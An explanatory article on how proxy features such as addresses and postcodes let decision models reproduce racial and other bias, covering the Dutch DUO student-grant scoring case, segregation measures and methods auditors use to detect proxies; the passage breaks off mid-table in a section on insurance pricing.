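# Proxy features such as neighbourhood and address, and what they do to fairness audits

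## What is a proxy feature, and why does an address reveal so much?

A proxy feature is an input to a decision that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which law or ethics forbids certain decisions to depend. The standard example of a proxy is the home address, which banks, insurers, employers and public agencies collect for ordinary reasons. Wherever people of different races or incomes live in different places, an address also indicates something about the resident's race and income. A decision rule can therefore omit race and still sort people by race, and an auditor who checks only the list of inputs will miss it.

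A well-documented case comes from the Netherlands, where students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant than those who live at home, and some have claimed the larger grant without moving out. Between 2012 and 2023 the agency that pays the grants, the Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs (DUO), used a scoring rule to help choose whom to investigate. The rule used the student's type of education, age, and distance from the parents' address, which DUO worked out from the postcodes of the two registered addresses. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the whole scoring table. A student aged 19 or 20 in higher professional education, the tier between vocational school and university, scored 95 ("very high risk") if she lived within a kilometre of her parents and 25 ("low risk") if she lived 20 to 50 kilometres away.

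The rule did not use ethnicity or country of birth. In May 2024 the national statistics office supplied group totals on the origins of the grant-holders, and Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, compared them with the scores in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). Of the 248,650 students who received the grant in February 2014, 22% had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. The share was 42 to 44% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11% among those more than 50 kilometres away. The rule placed students with such a background in a high-risk category twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) says this is because these students tend to settle nearer to their parents when they move out.

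More than 350,000 students received a score before the minister halted the system. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. DUO now picks the homes it visits at random, without individual profiles. A Dutch state commission wants the rest of the government to do the same, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*.

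### The basic terms

A model is any rule that turns recorded facts about a person into a prediction, a score or a decision, and those facts are its features. DUO's model was a table that a clerk could have applied by hand. Other models come from machine learning, in which a program searches past cases for patterns that predict the result. Proxy features occur in both kinds of model.

People use the word "proxy" loosely for two different things, which Tschantz (2022) distinguishes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes a correlation in the world, while "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what one model does. The correlation gives a feature its proxy capacity, which is how well someone could recover the protected attribute from that feature or from a set of features. Capacity comes in degrees, and auditors can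 measure it in several ways. Proxy use means that the feature influences the decision.

If a bank keeps postcodes for sending letters and never feeds them to its credit model, the postcode has capacity but the model doesn't use it. DUO's distance feature had both capacity and use. The shares of 42% and 11% show its capacity, and the scores of 95 and 25 show its use.

Capacity alone is weak grounds for accusing a feature of being a proxy, because almost any two interesting facts about people correlate a little. Tschantz warns that an auditor who searched for such correlations could accuse nearly every feature in a model. Even capacity and use together do not prove that anything is wrong. His example is a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. The result correlates with race, and a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia should use it, but it would be odd to say that the model was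 using the test as a stand-in for race.

Capacity also depends on the population. In another of his examples, the same feature might track race closely in Atlanta but hardly at all in the rest of Georgia, so a model's seller and its buyer can honestly disagree about whether it contains a proxy.

Leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs as a precaution is known as fairness through unawareness, and DUO's rule was fully consistent with this policy. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, call the policy ineffective because the remaining features still encode the missing attribute. A single feature, such as the first name on a CV, can be enough to reveal it, though sometimes it takes a combination, such as the list of websites a person has visited.

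### Where the correlation comes from

An address in the United States reveals something about a person's race because people of different races often live in different neighbourhoods. Lenders and the federal government worked for decades to keep them apart. Redlining is the refusal of loans, insurance and other financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of their residents' race or ethnicity. In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded neighbourhoods in 239 cities by how safe they were for property investment and outlined the lowest-graded ones in red. It gave the lowest grade to all but six of the country's majority-Black neighbourhoods.

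Historians still disagree about how much the maps influenced later lending, and most residents of the red areas were white. There is less dispute about the record of the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages. The agency used its manuals to tell banks to avoid areas with "inharmonious racial groups", and between 1945 and 1959 Black Americans received less than 2% of federally insured home loans. Congress outlawed redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

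The residential pattern has outlived the practice. Carlson, Logan and Won, in *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, followed Black and white residents of 219 metropolitan areas through 120 years of census records. They measure segregation with an index called Theil's H:

H = Σ tₘ(E − Eₘ) / (E·T)

Here E is the entropy of the whole area, which measures how uncertain you would be about the race of a resident picked at random. Eₘ is the uncertainty that remains once you know the resident lives in neighbourhood m, tₘ is the population of that neighbourhood, and T is the population of the whole area. H runs from 0, when every neighbourhood has the same racial mix as the whole area, to 1, when every neighbourhood has residents of only one race. The average H peaked at 0.739 in 1960 and had fallen to 0.389 by 2020.

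H can also be read as the share of the uncertainty about race that disappears once the neighbourhood is known. This reading matters more for audits because it measures how well neighbourhood works as a proxy for race. In 2020, knowing a typical metropolitan resident's neighbourhood still removed close to two fifths of the uncertainty about whether that resident was Black or white.

Coarser addresses do not solve the problem, because a lender that keeps only the name of the town still keeps a good part of the signal. Carlson and colleagues attribute nearly half of the 2020 figure to separation between whole communities, with 16% due to the divide between central cities and their suburbs and 33% due to divides between suburban towns.

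A full street address can reveal racial differences between blocks that a postcode averages out. The smallest unit in that study is a census block group, which contains many blocks, so it cannot measure segregation from one block to the next. *Reevaluating the Spatial Scale of Residential Segregation*, a study of four censuses, does measure it and finds that it accounts for roughly 40% of all Black–white segregation in metropolitan areas.

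Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Spatial Fairness*, argue that location deserves special attention because it correlates with several protected attributes at once, including race, national origin, gender and source of income, the last of which some US states protect in housing. Neighbourhoods also differ in socioeconomic status (a person's position in terms of income, wealth, education and occupation), which only some legal systems protect. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) accuses DUO of discriminating by race and also by socioeconomic status, because the scoring rule automatically raised the scores of students in vocational education.

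Black and white families with similar incomes often live in different kinds of neighbourhoods. Ethnographic research cited by Saxena and colleagues found that Black families earning at least $100,000 a year tend to live in neighbourhoods with the same disadvantages as those of the average white family earning $30,000 or less. A model that infers a family's income from its address will systematically underestimate how much these Black families earn.

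Public data is enough to exploit any of this. The US Census Bureau publishes the racial make-up and income of every census tract, an area of a few thousand people, and statistics offices elsewhere publish similar tables. Anyone with a list of addresses can add those figures to it in an afternoon. A machine learning program can learn the differences between postcodes from past decisions, without using the tables.

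### What an address is legitimately for

Addresses have many legitimate uses, which makes them harder to deal with. The risk of a river flooding a house depends on where the house stands, and the risk of burglary depends on the street. An employer who needs someone on site at five in the morning has reason to ask how long the journey takes. Distance on a map is a poor substitute for journey time. Saxena and colleagues note that journeys to a hospital from two houses equally far away by road can take very different amounts of time, depending on traffic and public transport. They reject the proposal to delete all proxy features because this would also remove relevant information, such as the crime rates that a postcode provides in mortgage underwriting.

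A ZIP code can indicate both flood risk and race, so a legitimate reason to include it does not show that a given model relies on the legitimate information. Two American investigations tried to check this. In 2017 the newsroom ProPublica compared car insurance premiums for drivers of equal risk and found that those in minority neighbourhoods paid more than those in mostly white ones. In 2016 Bloomberg found that Amazon's same-day delivery disproportionately left out minority neighbourhoods, and that income differences alone could not account for the gaps. Such evidence is more useful than a plausible explanation of why location matters, because plausible explanations are easy to produce.

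DUO had a plausible but untested reason to first check students registered near their parents, who can easily keep living at home. According to Amnesty International, the profile's designers relied on "experiences" and "common sense", and in more than a decade DUO neither substantiated the profile nor evaluated it.

### A town with two districts

In an invented example, a town has two districts of equal size and 1,000 applicants for a benefit, 500 from group A and 500 from group B.

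| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| South | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

If we know nothing about an applicant, the probability that they belong to group B is 50%. If we learn that they live in South, it rises to 80%, because 400 of the 500 people there belong to group B. Guessing everyone's group from their district is right for 800 people and wrong for 200. Those 200 matter a lot to any audit, because a rule that favours North also favours the 100 members of group B who live there.

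The town is not an extreme case. The most common measure of segregation is the index of dissimilarity. To calculate it, we find the difference between the shares of the two groups that live in each district, add up these differences and halve the total. North holds 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and South holds the rest, so the index is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6, usually written as 60. This means that 300 of the 500 members of group B would have to move north for the two groups to be distributed alike.

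America's Health Rankings, a yearly comparison of US states, calculates the same kind of index for Black and white households from census survey data for 2020–2024. State scores range from 46 in Delaware to 80 in Montana. The index tends to be high where one group is very small, as in Montana, because many tracts then have hardly any members of that group. On Theil's H, the town scores 0.28, well below the 0.389 that Carlson, Logan and Won report for American metropolitan areas.

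### How weak features add up

A Bayes factor is how many times more likely an observation is among members of a group than among non-members. In the town, 80% of group B lives in South and 20% of group A does, so a South address has a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of group B. The odds before the observation were 1 to 1, so multiplying them by 4 gives 4 to 1, which is the same 80% probability as before.

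This form makes it easy to add evidence, because we just multiply again for each new piece. Suppose the applicant's old school is twice as common among members of group B, the shop where she has a loyalty card is one and a half times as common, and her surname is three times as common.

| Feature | Bayes factor for group B | Probability of B from this feature alone | Probability of B from this feature and those above it |
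|---|---|---|---|
| South address | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| School | 2 | 67% | 89% |
| Shop | 1.5 | 60% | 92% |
| Surname | 3 | 75% | 97% |

No single item in the table would convince anybody, but together they give odds of 36 to 1. If a company deleted the address, the other three items would still give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, which is higher than the address gives alone.

The multiplication is valid only if the features are independent within each group, and real features often overlap. If every child in South attends the South school, the school adds no information once the address is known, so its Bayes factor given the address is 1. The Dutch figures contain a similar overlap. Among students in the lowest tier of vocational education, Algorithm Audit found a non-European background in 57.5% of those who lived within a kilometre of their parents and 53.5% of those who lived far away, so distance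 added very little information for these students. Distance still made a difference for the other types of education. Among university students living more than 50 kilometres from their parents, the share was 9.5%.

Age had the opposite effect. The rule gave higher scores to younger students, and students with a non-European background were older on average, so the age feature lowered their scores somewhat, but not enough to cancel the effect of the other two features.

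Features can reveal more in combination than they do separately. The language a family speaks at home is a modest clue to whether they are immigrants, as Tschantz notes, and becomes a much better one when the country is also known. A family that speaks Spanish at home is more likely to be an immigrant family in Oslo than in Madrid. In the extreme case, two yes-or-no features are each "yes" half the time in both groups, but their values always match for members of group A and always differ for members of group B. Neither feature alone has any capacity to predict group membership, but the two together identify everyone's group, so an auditor who tested the features one at a time would pass them both.

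### Three things called a proxy

Much confusion in this field arises because "proxy" has three meanings. In the sense used so far, a proxy is an input that reveals a protected attribute, such as the postcode in a credit model.

Auditors, however, often use the word "proxy" for their own estimates of a protected attribute. A lender may hold no record of its customers' race, so an auditor who wants to compare approval rates by race must estimate it. In the United States, auditors often do this with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a formula that uses surname and place of residence. A clearer name for the result is an imputed attribute, because the auditor produces it and the model being audited may never have used it. Holstege and colleagues also lacked data on individual students' origins, so they used group totals to estimate that 41% of the students in the cluster with the most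 high-risk labels had a non-European background, against 10% in the cluster with the fewest. The auditor's estimate and the model's bias can both depend on residential segregation, which is why they are easy to confuse.

"Proxy" has a third use, meaning a stand-in for the outcome a model is supposed to predict. A hospital that wants to find its neediest patients may train a model to predict their costs, because it has bills on file and no direct record of need. A parole board wants to know who will reoffend, but its data show only who was convicted again, and some offenders are never caught while some innocent people are convicted. Tschantz grants that one could call this "proxying" but leaves it out of his account of proxy discrimination. The errors it causes are usually called label bias. They can vary by neighbourhood, since police make more arrests in poorer ones, as Ceccon and colleagues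 note. But an auditor could remove every revealing input without correcting these errors, because they come from what the model was trained to predict.

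## How do auditors find the proxies in a model?

Auditors first test whether a model's features can predict the protected attribute, and then whether the model uses them as proxies for it. The first test requires only a dataset that lists people's features alongside their protected attribute. The second requires access to the model, or at least a way to feed it cases and look at the results.

### Average measures of capacity

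The simplest measures of capacity summarise the relation between a feature and an attribute in one number for the whole population. A reader can calculate them by hand for the two-district town, where 400 of the 500 members of group A live in North and 400 of the 500 members of group B live in South.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. Ignoring its sign, it ranges from 0 for no such relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If we code South and group B as 1, and North and group A as 0, the correlation between district and group is 0.6. Because the two groups are equal in size, as are the two districts, this equals the share of group B living in South (80%) minus the share of group A living there (20%).

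Cramér's V is a similar measure for features with many categories and no natural order, such as postcodes. If district and group were unrelated, each of the four cells in the table would contain 250 people. Each actual count differs from that by 150. Squaring this difference and dividing by 250 gives 90 per cell, or 360 in total. Dividing 360 by the 1,000 applicants and taking the square root gives 0.6 again.

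Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty about a person's group that disappears when we learn their district. Before we learn the district, the uncertainty is 1 bit, as with a fair coin toss. Once we know it, the chances are 80 to 20, which leaves 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Theil's H is the mutual information divided by the starting uncertainty, which is 1 bit here, so the town's score is also 0.28.

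AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a random member of the group ranks above a random non-member when we sort everyone by the feature, with ties counting as half. Suppose we rank South above North and draw one person from each group. In 64% of pairs, the member of B lives in South and the member of A lives in North. In another 32%, both live in the same district, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. We can also count how often we guess a person's group wrong from their district, which is 20% of the time in the town.

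| Measure | Useless feature | Two-district town | Perfect feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Cramér's V | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Errors when guessing the group | 50% | 20% | 0% |

The 0.28 and the 0.80 describe the same 1,000 people, but someone might allow the district after seeing only the 0.28 or ban it after seeing only the 0.80.

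A feature can also be a weak proxy on average but reveal the group of a few people with certainty. Suppose that 30 of the applicants live in a hostel with its own postcode, and all 30 are from group B, so the postcode reveals their group. The correlation between living in the hostel and belonging to group B is still only 0.18, and guessing B for the hostel residents and A for everyone else would be wrong for 47% of the applicants.

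A low average score can hide a strong proxy in real data too. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) looked for proxies in the UCI Adult dataset, which holds records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. Researchers use it to practise predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. The strongest candidate was "relationship", the person's relation to the householder, which had a mutual information of 0.271 with sex on a scale from 0 to 1. That score looks low, but 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands were men and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives were women. The score is an average over all categories, and others, such as "own child" and "not in family", contained thousands of people of each sex.

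### Predicting the attribute from all the features

Measures that test one feature at a time miss proxies that appear only when features are combined. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a boys' school that started admitting girls. Once the school has many female graduates, neither attendance nor age alone reveals much about a person's sex, but anyone who went there and is old enough to have left before the change must be a man. An auditor could add a variable for "attended before the change", but would have to think of it first. Location data offer many more such combinations, since some advertising systems can place a phone to within a metre, which is enough to tell the men's bathroom from the women's.

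Auditors usually train a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the other features, and use its accuracy to measure those features' capacity to act as proxies. The method goes back to *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014), which describes a case where Alice runs an algorithm and Bob has to check it without seeing it. If Bob cannot predict people's race from the data Alice feeds in, her algorithm cannot be sorting people by race either, however it works, so she can keep it secret.

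They score Bob's predictions by the balanced error rate, which is the average of his error rates among members and non-members of the group. Ordinary accuracy would mislead when one group is small. If 95% of people belong to group A, Bob can be right 95% of the time by always guessing A, but his balanced error rate is 50%, the same as random guessing. In the two-district town, his balanced error rate is 20%.

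Feldman and colleagues tie the acceptable error rate to a US rule of thumb for hiring, under which a selection process is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the other's. Take a decision rule that selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and sits exactly on that line, so that it selects 1.25β of the other group. Now use its decisions to guess people's groups, counting everyone it selects as advantaged and everyone it rejects as disadvantaged. The guess is wrong for β of the disadvantaged group and for 1 − 1.25β of the other, so the balanced error rate is

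(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

A rule with a wider gap would give a better guess. So if no predictor can get its error rate down to this figure, no decision rule that uses the same features and selects a share β of the disadvantaged group can break the 80% rule. For a rule that selects 40% of the disadvantaged group, the cutoff is 45%. The town's error rate of 20% is far below that, and a rule that approved only people from North would break the 80% rule by accepting 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

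This standard is demanding because data fail it if anyone can guess the attribute even slightly better than chance. The standard also gets weaker as β shrinks. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could interview many members of the protected group with no intention of hiring them, which would lower β and move the cutoff towards 50%.

The guarantee also depends on how well the best possible predictor could guess people's groups from the features. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that a high error rate when guessing groups from the model's own decisions is not enough to declare the model safe. A rule that approves 1% of group A and 0.1% of group B favours A ten to one, but it rejects nearly everybody, so guessing people's groups from its decisions gives a balanced error rate of 49.6%.

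In practice no one knows the best way to predict the protected attribute, so the result depends on the model that the auditor trains to predict it. Suppose the attribute equals one feature multiplied by another. Tschantz notes that a model that can only add up weighted features would struggle to reconstruct it, while a more flexible model could. An auditor who uses a simple model could therefore miss proxies that a more complex model would use. Weerts and colleagues recommend that the auditor use the same kind of model as the one under audit. This also keeps the auditor from concluding that a simple model uses patterns it cannot represent.

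### Looking for the most revealing region

Joint prediction finds combinations of features, but its result is an average over everyone, so it can still miss the hostel. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test that searches a single feature for its most revealing part. Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods, so it stands to gain if lenders adopt them.

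For each group, the auditor calculates the base rate, π, which is the group's share of the whole population, and then divides the feature into regions. With a feature such as postcode, each value is a region. With a numeric feature such as income or distance, the auditor sorts everyone by value and cuts the list into equal slices, such as tenths. Wide slices dilute small pockets where the group is concentrated. Narrow slices produce high shares by chance, and with only one person in each, the highest share would always be 100%.

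The auditor then calculates the group's share of the people in each region, keeps the highest, and compares it with a threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

B is the Bayes factor that the auditor requires to call something a proxy. T is the share the group would have in a region if being there multiplied the odds of membership by B. In the two-district town, π is 0.5, and the highest share of group B is the 80% in South. If the auditor sets B at 3, T is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and the test flags South. If the auditor sets B at 19, T is 9.5/10 = 0.95 and South passes. The results differ because a South address has a Bayes factor of 4, which is above 3 but below 19.

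Fixing B and letting T vary requires the same strength of evidence for every group. Flagging any region where a group's share reaches 95% would be simpler, but it would require much stronger evidence for small groups than for large ones, leaving small minorities with almost no protection. A 95% share takes a Bayes factor of only 4.75 for a group that makes up 80% of the population, 19 for one that makes up half, and about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

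Because the test picks out the highest share, it also picks out shares that are high by chance, especially in regions with few people. Sharma therefore suggests comparing the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of each share instead of the share itself. For South, with 400 people out of 500, the lower estimate is about 0.77, which is still above the threshold at B = 3. For the hostel, with 30 out of 30, it is about 0.94, which is above the threshold at B = 3 but just below it at B = 19.

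Sharma tried the test on three synthetic features, using 10,000 invented people, 20% of whom belonged to the group. The first feature was a smooth ramp, where membership became steadily more likely as the value rose. The second had a local pocket near the middle of its range, where almost everyone belonged to the group. The third was a yes-or-no feature that was "yes" for only 1% of people, nearly all of them members. The averages at the strongest setting were as follows.

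| Feature | Regional test | Correlation | AUC | Cramér's V | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ramp | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.315 |
| Local pocket | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.147 |
| Rare value | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.014 |

The regional test gives all three features a similar score, well above the threshold of 0.826 for B = 19. Correlation misses the pocket completely, because members and non-members have about the same average value.

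This comparison slightly understates how well the older measures can detect the pocket. Cramér's V is fairly high, at 0.61. The AUC is only 0.52 because it comes from ranking people by the raw value of the feature, which cannot detect a pocket in the middle of the range. A decision tree, a model made of a series of if-then questions, could learn that the middle slice differs from the rest, and ranking people by its predictions would raise the AUC to about 0.74. An auditor who used joint prediction with a reasonably flexible model would have found this pocket.

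The rare value is stronger evidence for the regional test, since every average measure gives it a low score. Whether that low score is a failure depends on what the audit is for. A feature that exposes 1% of people can hardly change a group's overall approval rate, but it can determine what happens to those people. The regional test, however, tends to miss proxies that only just reach the threshold. When Sharma built features exactly at the threshold for B = 19, the average scores were between 0.74 and 0.81.

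On the UCI Adult data, Sharma tested every value of each categorical feature at B = 19. The table below shows some of the results. The test flagged every value in it except the last.

| Value | Group | Group's share of all records | Threshold | Group's share of records with this value | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | Male | 66.8% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 0.225 |
| Wife | Female | 33.2% | 90.4% | 99.9% | 0.055 |
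| Works in private household service | Female | 33.2% | 90.4% | 94.2% | 0.004 |
| Born in Haiti | Black | 9.6% | 66.8% | 96.0% | 0.003 |
| Born in China | Asian-Pacific Islander | 3.1% | 37.9% | 97.5% | 0.008 |
| Born in the Dominican Republic | Other | 0.8% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 0.001 |
| Born in the United States | Asian-Pacific Islander | 3.1% | 37.9% | 1.0% | 0.035 |

Mutual information ranks birth in the United States above birth in China as a clue to being Asian-Pacific Islander. It does so because an American birthplace makes membership less likely for 43,832 people, and the measure counts evidence against membership just like evidence for it. The regional test looks only for places where the group is concentrated, and it names the values responsible, so an auditor could merge or drop a few countries and keep the rest of the feature. (Sharma also proposes a way of altering flagged features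 so that they reveal less.)

Treating small groups equally has a drawback, as the Dominican Republic shows. The test flags birth there as revealing membership of a particular group, but four out of five people born there do not belong to that group. Their odds of belonging are still more than 19 times higher than in the data as a whole, so the result is correct by the test's standard, but a lender could fairly object that a clue that is usually wrong reveals very little.

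Lenders seldom know their customers' race and have to estimate it, which is a bigger problem for anyone auditing addresses. Suppose an estimator gives every true member of a group a probability of 0.9 and every non-member 0.1. In a region where the group's true share is 95%, the estimated share will be 86%, so a real proxy can fall below the threshold. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold by the matching amount, which works only if the estimator's errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. BISG estimates race partly from where a person lives, so the correction fails for ZIP codes, as Sharma acknowledges.

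### From capacity to use

An auditor can often test whether a model uses a single feature, such as postcode, simply by taking a real case, changing only that feature and running the model again. Weerts and colleagues suggest this test for anyone who can send cases to a model, and they regard a changed score or decision as possible evidence that the model uses the feature. With a scoring table like DUO's, the auditor can see this from the table itself.

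This kind of test ignores other features that would change along with the one being edited. Weerts and colleagues imagine a hiring model that gives almost no weight to a candidate's degree subject and a lot to years of programming experience. Software engineering students start programming earlier, so studying a different subject would have changed the candidate's score considerably, but editing only the degree subject on the form barely changes it. Testing combinations of features is harder still, because the auditor has to know which values to change together. For example, it is hard to list which pixels to alter in a photograph so that only the person's skin colour changes.

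A feature can also reveal a protected trait and influence a decision without the model using the part of the feature that reveals the trait. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that serves four ZIP codes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the two mostly white ZIP codes, it is using ZIP code in place of race. If it lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black ZIP code, perhaps because both are suburbs, ZIP code still decides who gets a loan and could still reveal race, but the bank's choice of ZIP codes is unrelated to race.

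Datta and colleagues write the model out as a program and examine its parts one by one. A part might be the condition "the ZIP code is one of these two". For each part, they calculate how strongly its result is associated with the protected attribute and how much it influences the final decision. If both figures exceed limits the auditor has chosen, their algorithm reports the part as proxy use.

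Their measure of association is a version of mutual information that runs from 0 to 1:

d = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X,Z)

X is the result of the part and Z is the protected attribute. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know Z, H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once we know X, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about both together. For the condition "lives in South", H(X|Z) and H(Z|X) are each 0.72 bits and H(X,Z) is 1.72 bits, so d is 0.16.

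A part of the model scores highly on this measure only if it predicts the attribute and the attribute predicts it. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. Someone who knows a person's locker number can work out their sex, but can't work out the number from their sex alone, so the association is weak. A step in the model that works out the locker room from the number would have a perfect association with sex. Similarly, a full ZIP code may score low while a condition that sorts ZIP codes into two racial groups scores high.

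Auditors measure the influence of a part of the model by replacing its result for one person with its result for another person picked at random, and counting how often the decision changes. If the town approves everyone in North and no one in South, a random swap changes the district, and therefore the decision, half the time, so the influence is 0.5.

This approach can catch a lender that is hiding what it does. Suppose a lender in the town approves North applicants who are keen to borrow and South applicants who are not, knowing that the South applicants it approves will probably turn the loan down. If half of each group in each district is keen, the lender approves 50% of both group A and group B, so comparing approval rates reveals no difference. But the district condition inside the model still has an association of 0.16, and a random swap still changes half the decisions.

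This method requires access to the model's internals, and Datta and colleagues prove that this is hard to avoid. They list four properties that a definition of proxy use should have. A model that uses the protected attribute directly should count as using a proxy, and it should still count if it works out the attribute from other inputs. Adding an input that the model ignores should make no difference. A model whose inputs are all independent of the attribute should never count. No definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy all four, because the step that reconstructs the attribute can cancel out in the model as a whole. Their own definition depends on how the program is written, so a dishonest company could write its program to escape detection.

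Tests of the method used small models trained on public data. One was a decision tree trained on the Adult data, with sex removed, to predict income, as a bank might do to decide on loans. The first variable the tree used was "relationship", which was strongly associated with sex and had a large influence on the predictions. The other cases are less clear. In the model trained on a Japanese credit dataset of 125 people, the strongest candidate for a proxy was a check of whether the applicant was jobless, and its association with sex was only 0.020.

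The third case came from a lawsuit over promotions among firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The decision rule as a whole had an association of 0.044 with minority status, while the parts for captains and lieutenants had associations of 0.060 and 0.051, not necessarily in that order. The overall figure obscured the fact that everyone who met the standard for lieutenant was white. These differences are small and come from 118 firefighters, so they are more useful for deciding where to look than for proving anything.

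Datta and colleagues leave it to human experts to decide whether a reported use of a proxy is acceptable. They suggest that a bank might be allowed to ask about joblessness because it matters for repaying a loan. Their program handles decision trees and similar models, but they say that a deep learning model would be too large for it.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, start from one person's decision instead. They look for the smallest sets of facts about the person that are enough to guarantee the outcome. If every such set either includes the protected attribute or fits people from only one group, they call the decision biased. In their example, based on a German credit dataset, a man called Yahya gets a good rating. The explanation includes that he is single and wants to buy a car. The data contain no single women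 borrowing for a car, so the explanation fits only men. The finding depends on that gap in the data, and a new record of a single woman borrowing for a car would overturn it. The method is so far only a proof of concept.

### Red, yellow and green lists

Lenders in the United States have reviewed their models for discrimination for decades, and their methods are simpler than most of these. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how these reviews work. A lender usually begins by rating the model's risk, and looks most closely at models that directly affect customers, such as those that approve loans or set prices.

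Staff read the list of inputs, remove protected characteristics, and ask whether each remaining feature has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. They then run a statistical check for features that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", as one lawyer put it. A regulator said that lenders often record the results in colour-coded lists of variables. Red variables may not go into a model, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

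Such lists are quick to apply and easy to show to an examiner. But they classify features before anyone knows how a particular model will use them, so they cover capacity and plausibility but not use. Whether a list bars or allows ZIP code, the same rule applies to the bank that lends in one white and one Black suburb and to the bank that avoids Black neighbourhoods. Checking for an intuitive connection is also weak protection, as DUO's untested profile showed.

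The interviews also suggest that lenders look for proxies for only some of the characteristics the law protects. One engineer said that firms mostly tested for race and sex and were "not very interested" in other protected characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied. Many lenders also keep data on race away from the people who build their models, for fear that using it would count as discrimination. A separate team runs the tests. According to another account, the builders may hear only that they must change the model, without seeing the analysis that would show which feature is causing the problem.

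One lender lets its model builders use an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs. Someone who compared the scores of 150 versions of a model could work out a good deal about customers' race, which the lender was trying to keep out.

### Thresholds, false alarms and combinations

With all of these methods, someone has to decide how much capacity or use is too much. Tschantz warns that nearly every feature has some capacity. The warning also applies to use, because some learning programs give at least a little weight to anything slightly linked to the outcome. He advises auditors to rank features by the size of the effect and start with the largest. That helps an auditor with limited time, but a lender still has to know where on the ranking to stop.

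Auditors who use the regional test still have to make the choice, but they make it explicitly. In California census data from 2018, Sharma found that people without a high-school diploma were more likely than others to belong to the category "some other race". At B = 3, the cautious estimate of the group's share was 0.29 and the threshold was 0.28, so education narrowly counted as a proxy. At B = 19, it would easily have counted as one. US regulators have not settled the matter, and one lawyer told Black and colleagues that there was still "no concrete, crispy, guidance".

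Sharma suggests setting B by looking at features that lenders already consider acceptable, such as credit scores, which differ between demographic groups. This would make a lender's decisions more consistent, but it would also assume that the features already in use are acceptable, which is one of the things an audit should check.

The more possible proxies auditors check, the more false alarms they get. Suppose a lender has 100 postcodes with ten customers in each, and customers from two equally large groups are scattered among them at random. The chance that a given postcode has eight or more members of group B is about 5.5%, so we should expect five or six postcodes to look at least as revealing as South, even with no segregation. Weerts and colleagues warn that the problem grows very quickly when auditors also search through subgroups and combinations of features. Retesting the apparent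 proxies on a fresh set of customers would remove most of the false alarms, provided the lender has enough customers left over.

The most serious gap in the one-feature tests, as Sharma accepts, is that they miss combinations of features. In the earlier example of the address, school, shop and surname, no single Bayes factor was higher than 4, so all four features pass at B = 19. But together they give a 97% probability of belonging to group B, above the 95% threshold. Datta and colleagues' program, which searches through a model's parts, has a similar weakness. It would not report parts that each have a weak influence, even though many of them can add up to a strong one.

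Predicting the protected attribute from all the features together can catch combinations that act as proxies, but with enough features it will find one in almost any dataset. Datta and colleagues expect any protected attribute to be predictable from a long enough list of inputs, and banning all such lists would rule out most machine learning. An auditor who gets a high score on this joint test therefore learns that the model could be reconstructing the protected attribute, but not which features are responsible.

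## Does removing the proxy or hiding the protected attribute solve the problem?

Fairness through unawareness keeps the protected attribute out of a model, and a stricter policy also deletes the attribute's proxies. A hidden attribute often still influences the decision. Deleting the proxies can remove that influence, but it also discards any other useful information they contain. Both effects are easy to measure in insurance, where we can compare each price with the loss the insurer expects to pay.

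### How the group effect moves into the address

Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the two-district town want insurance, and their expected losses per year are as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
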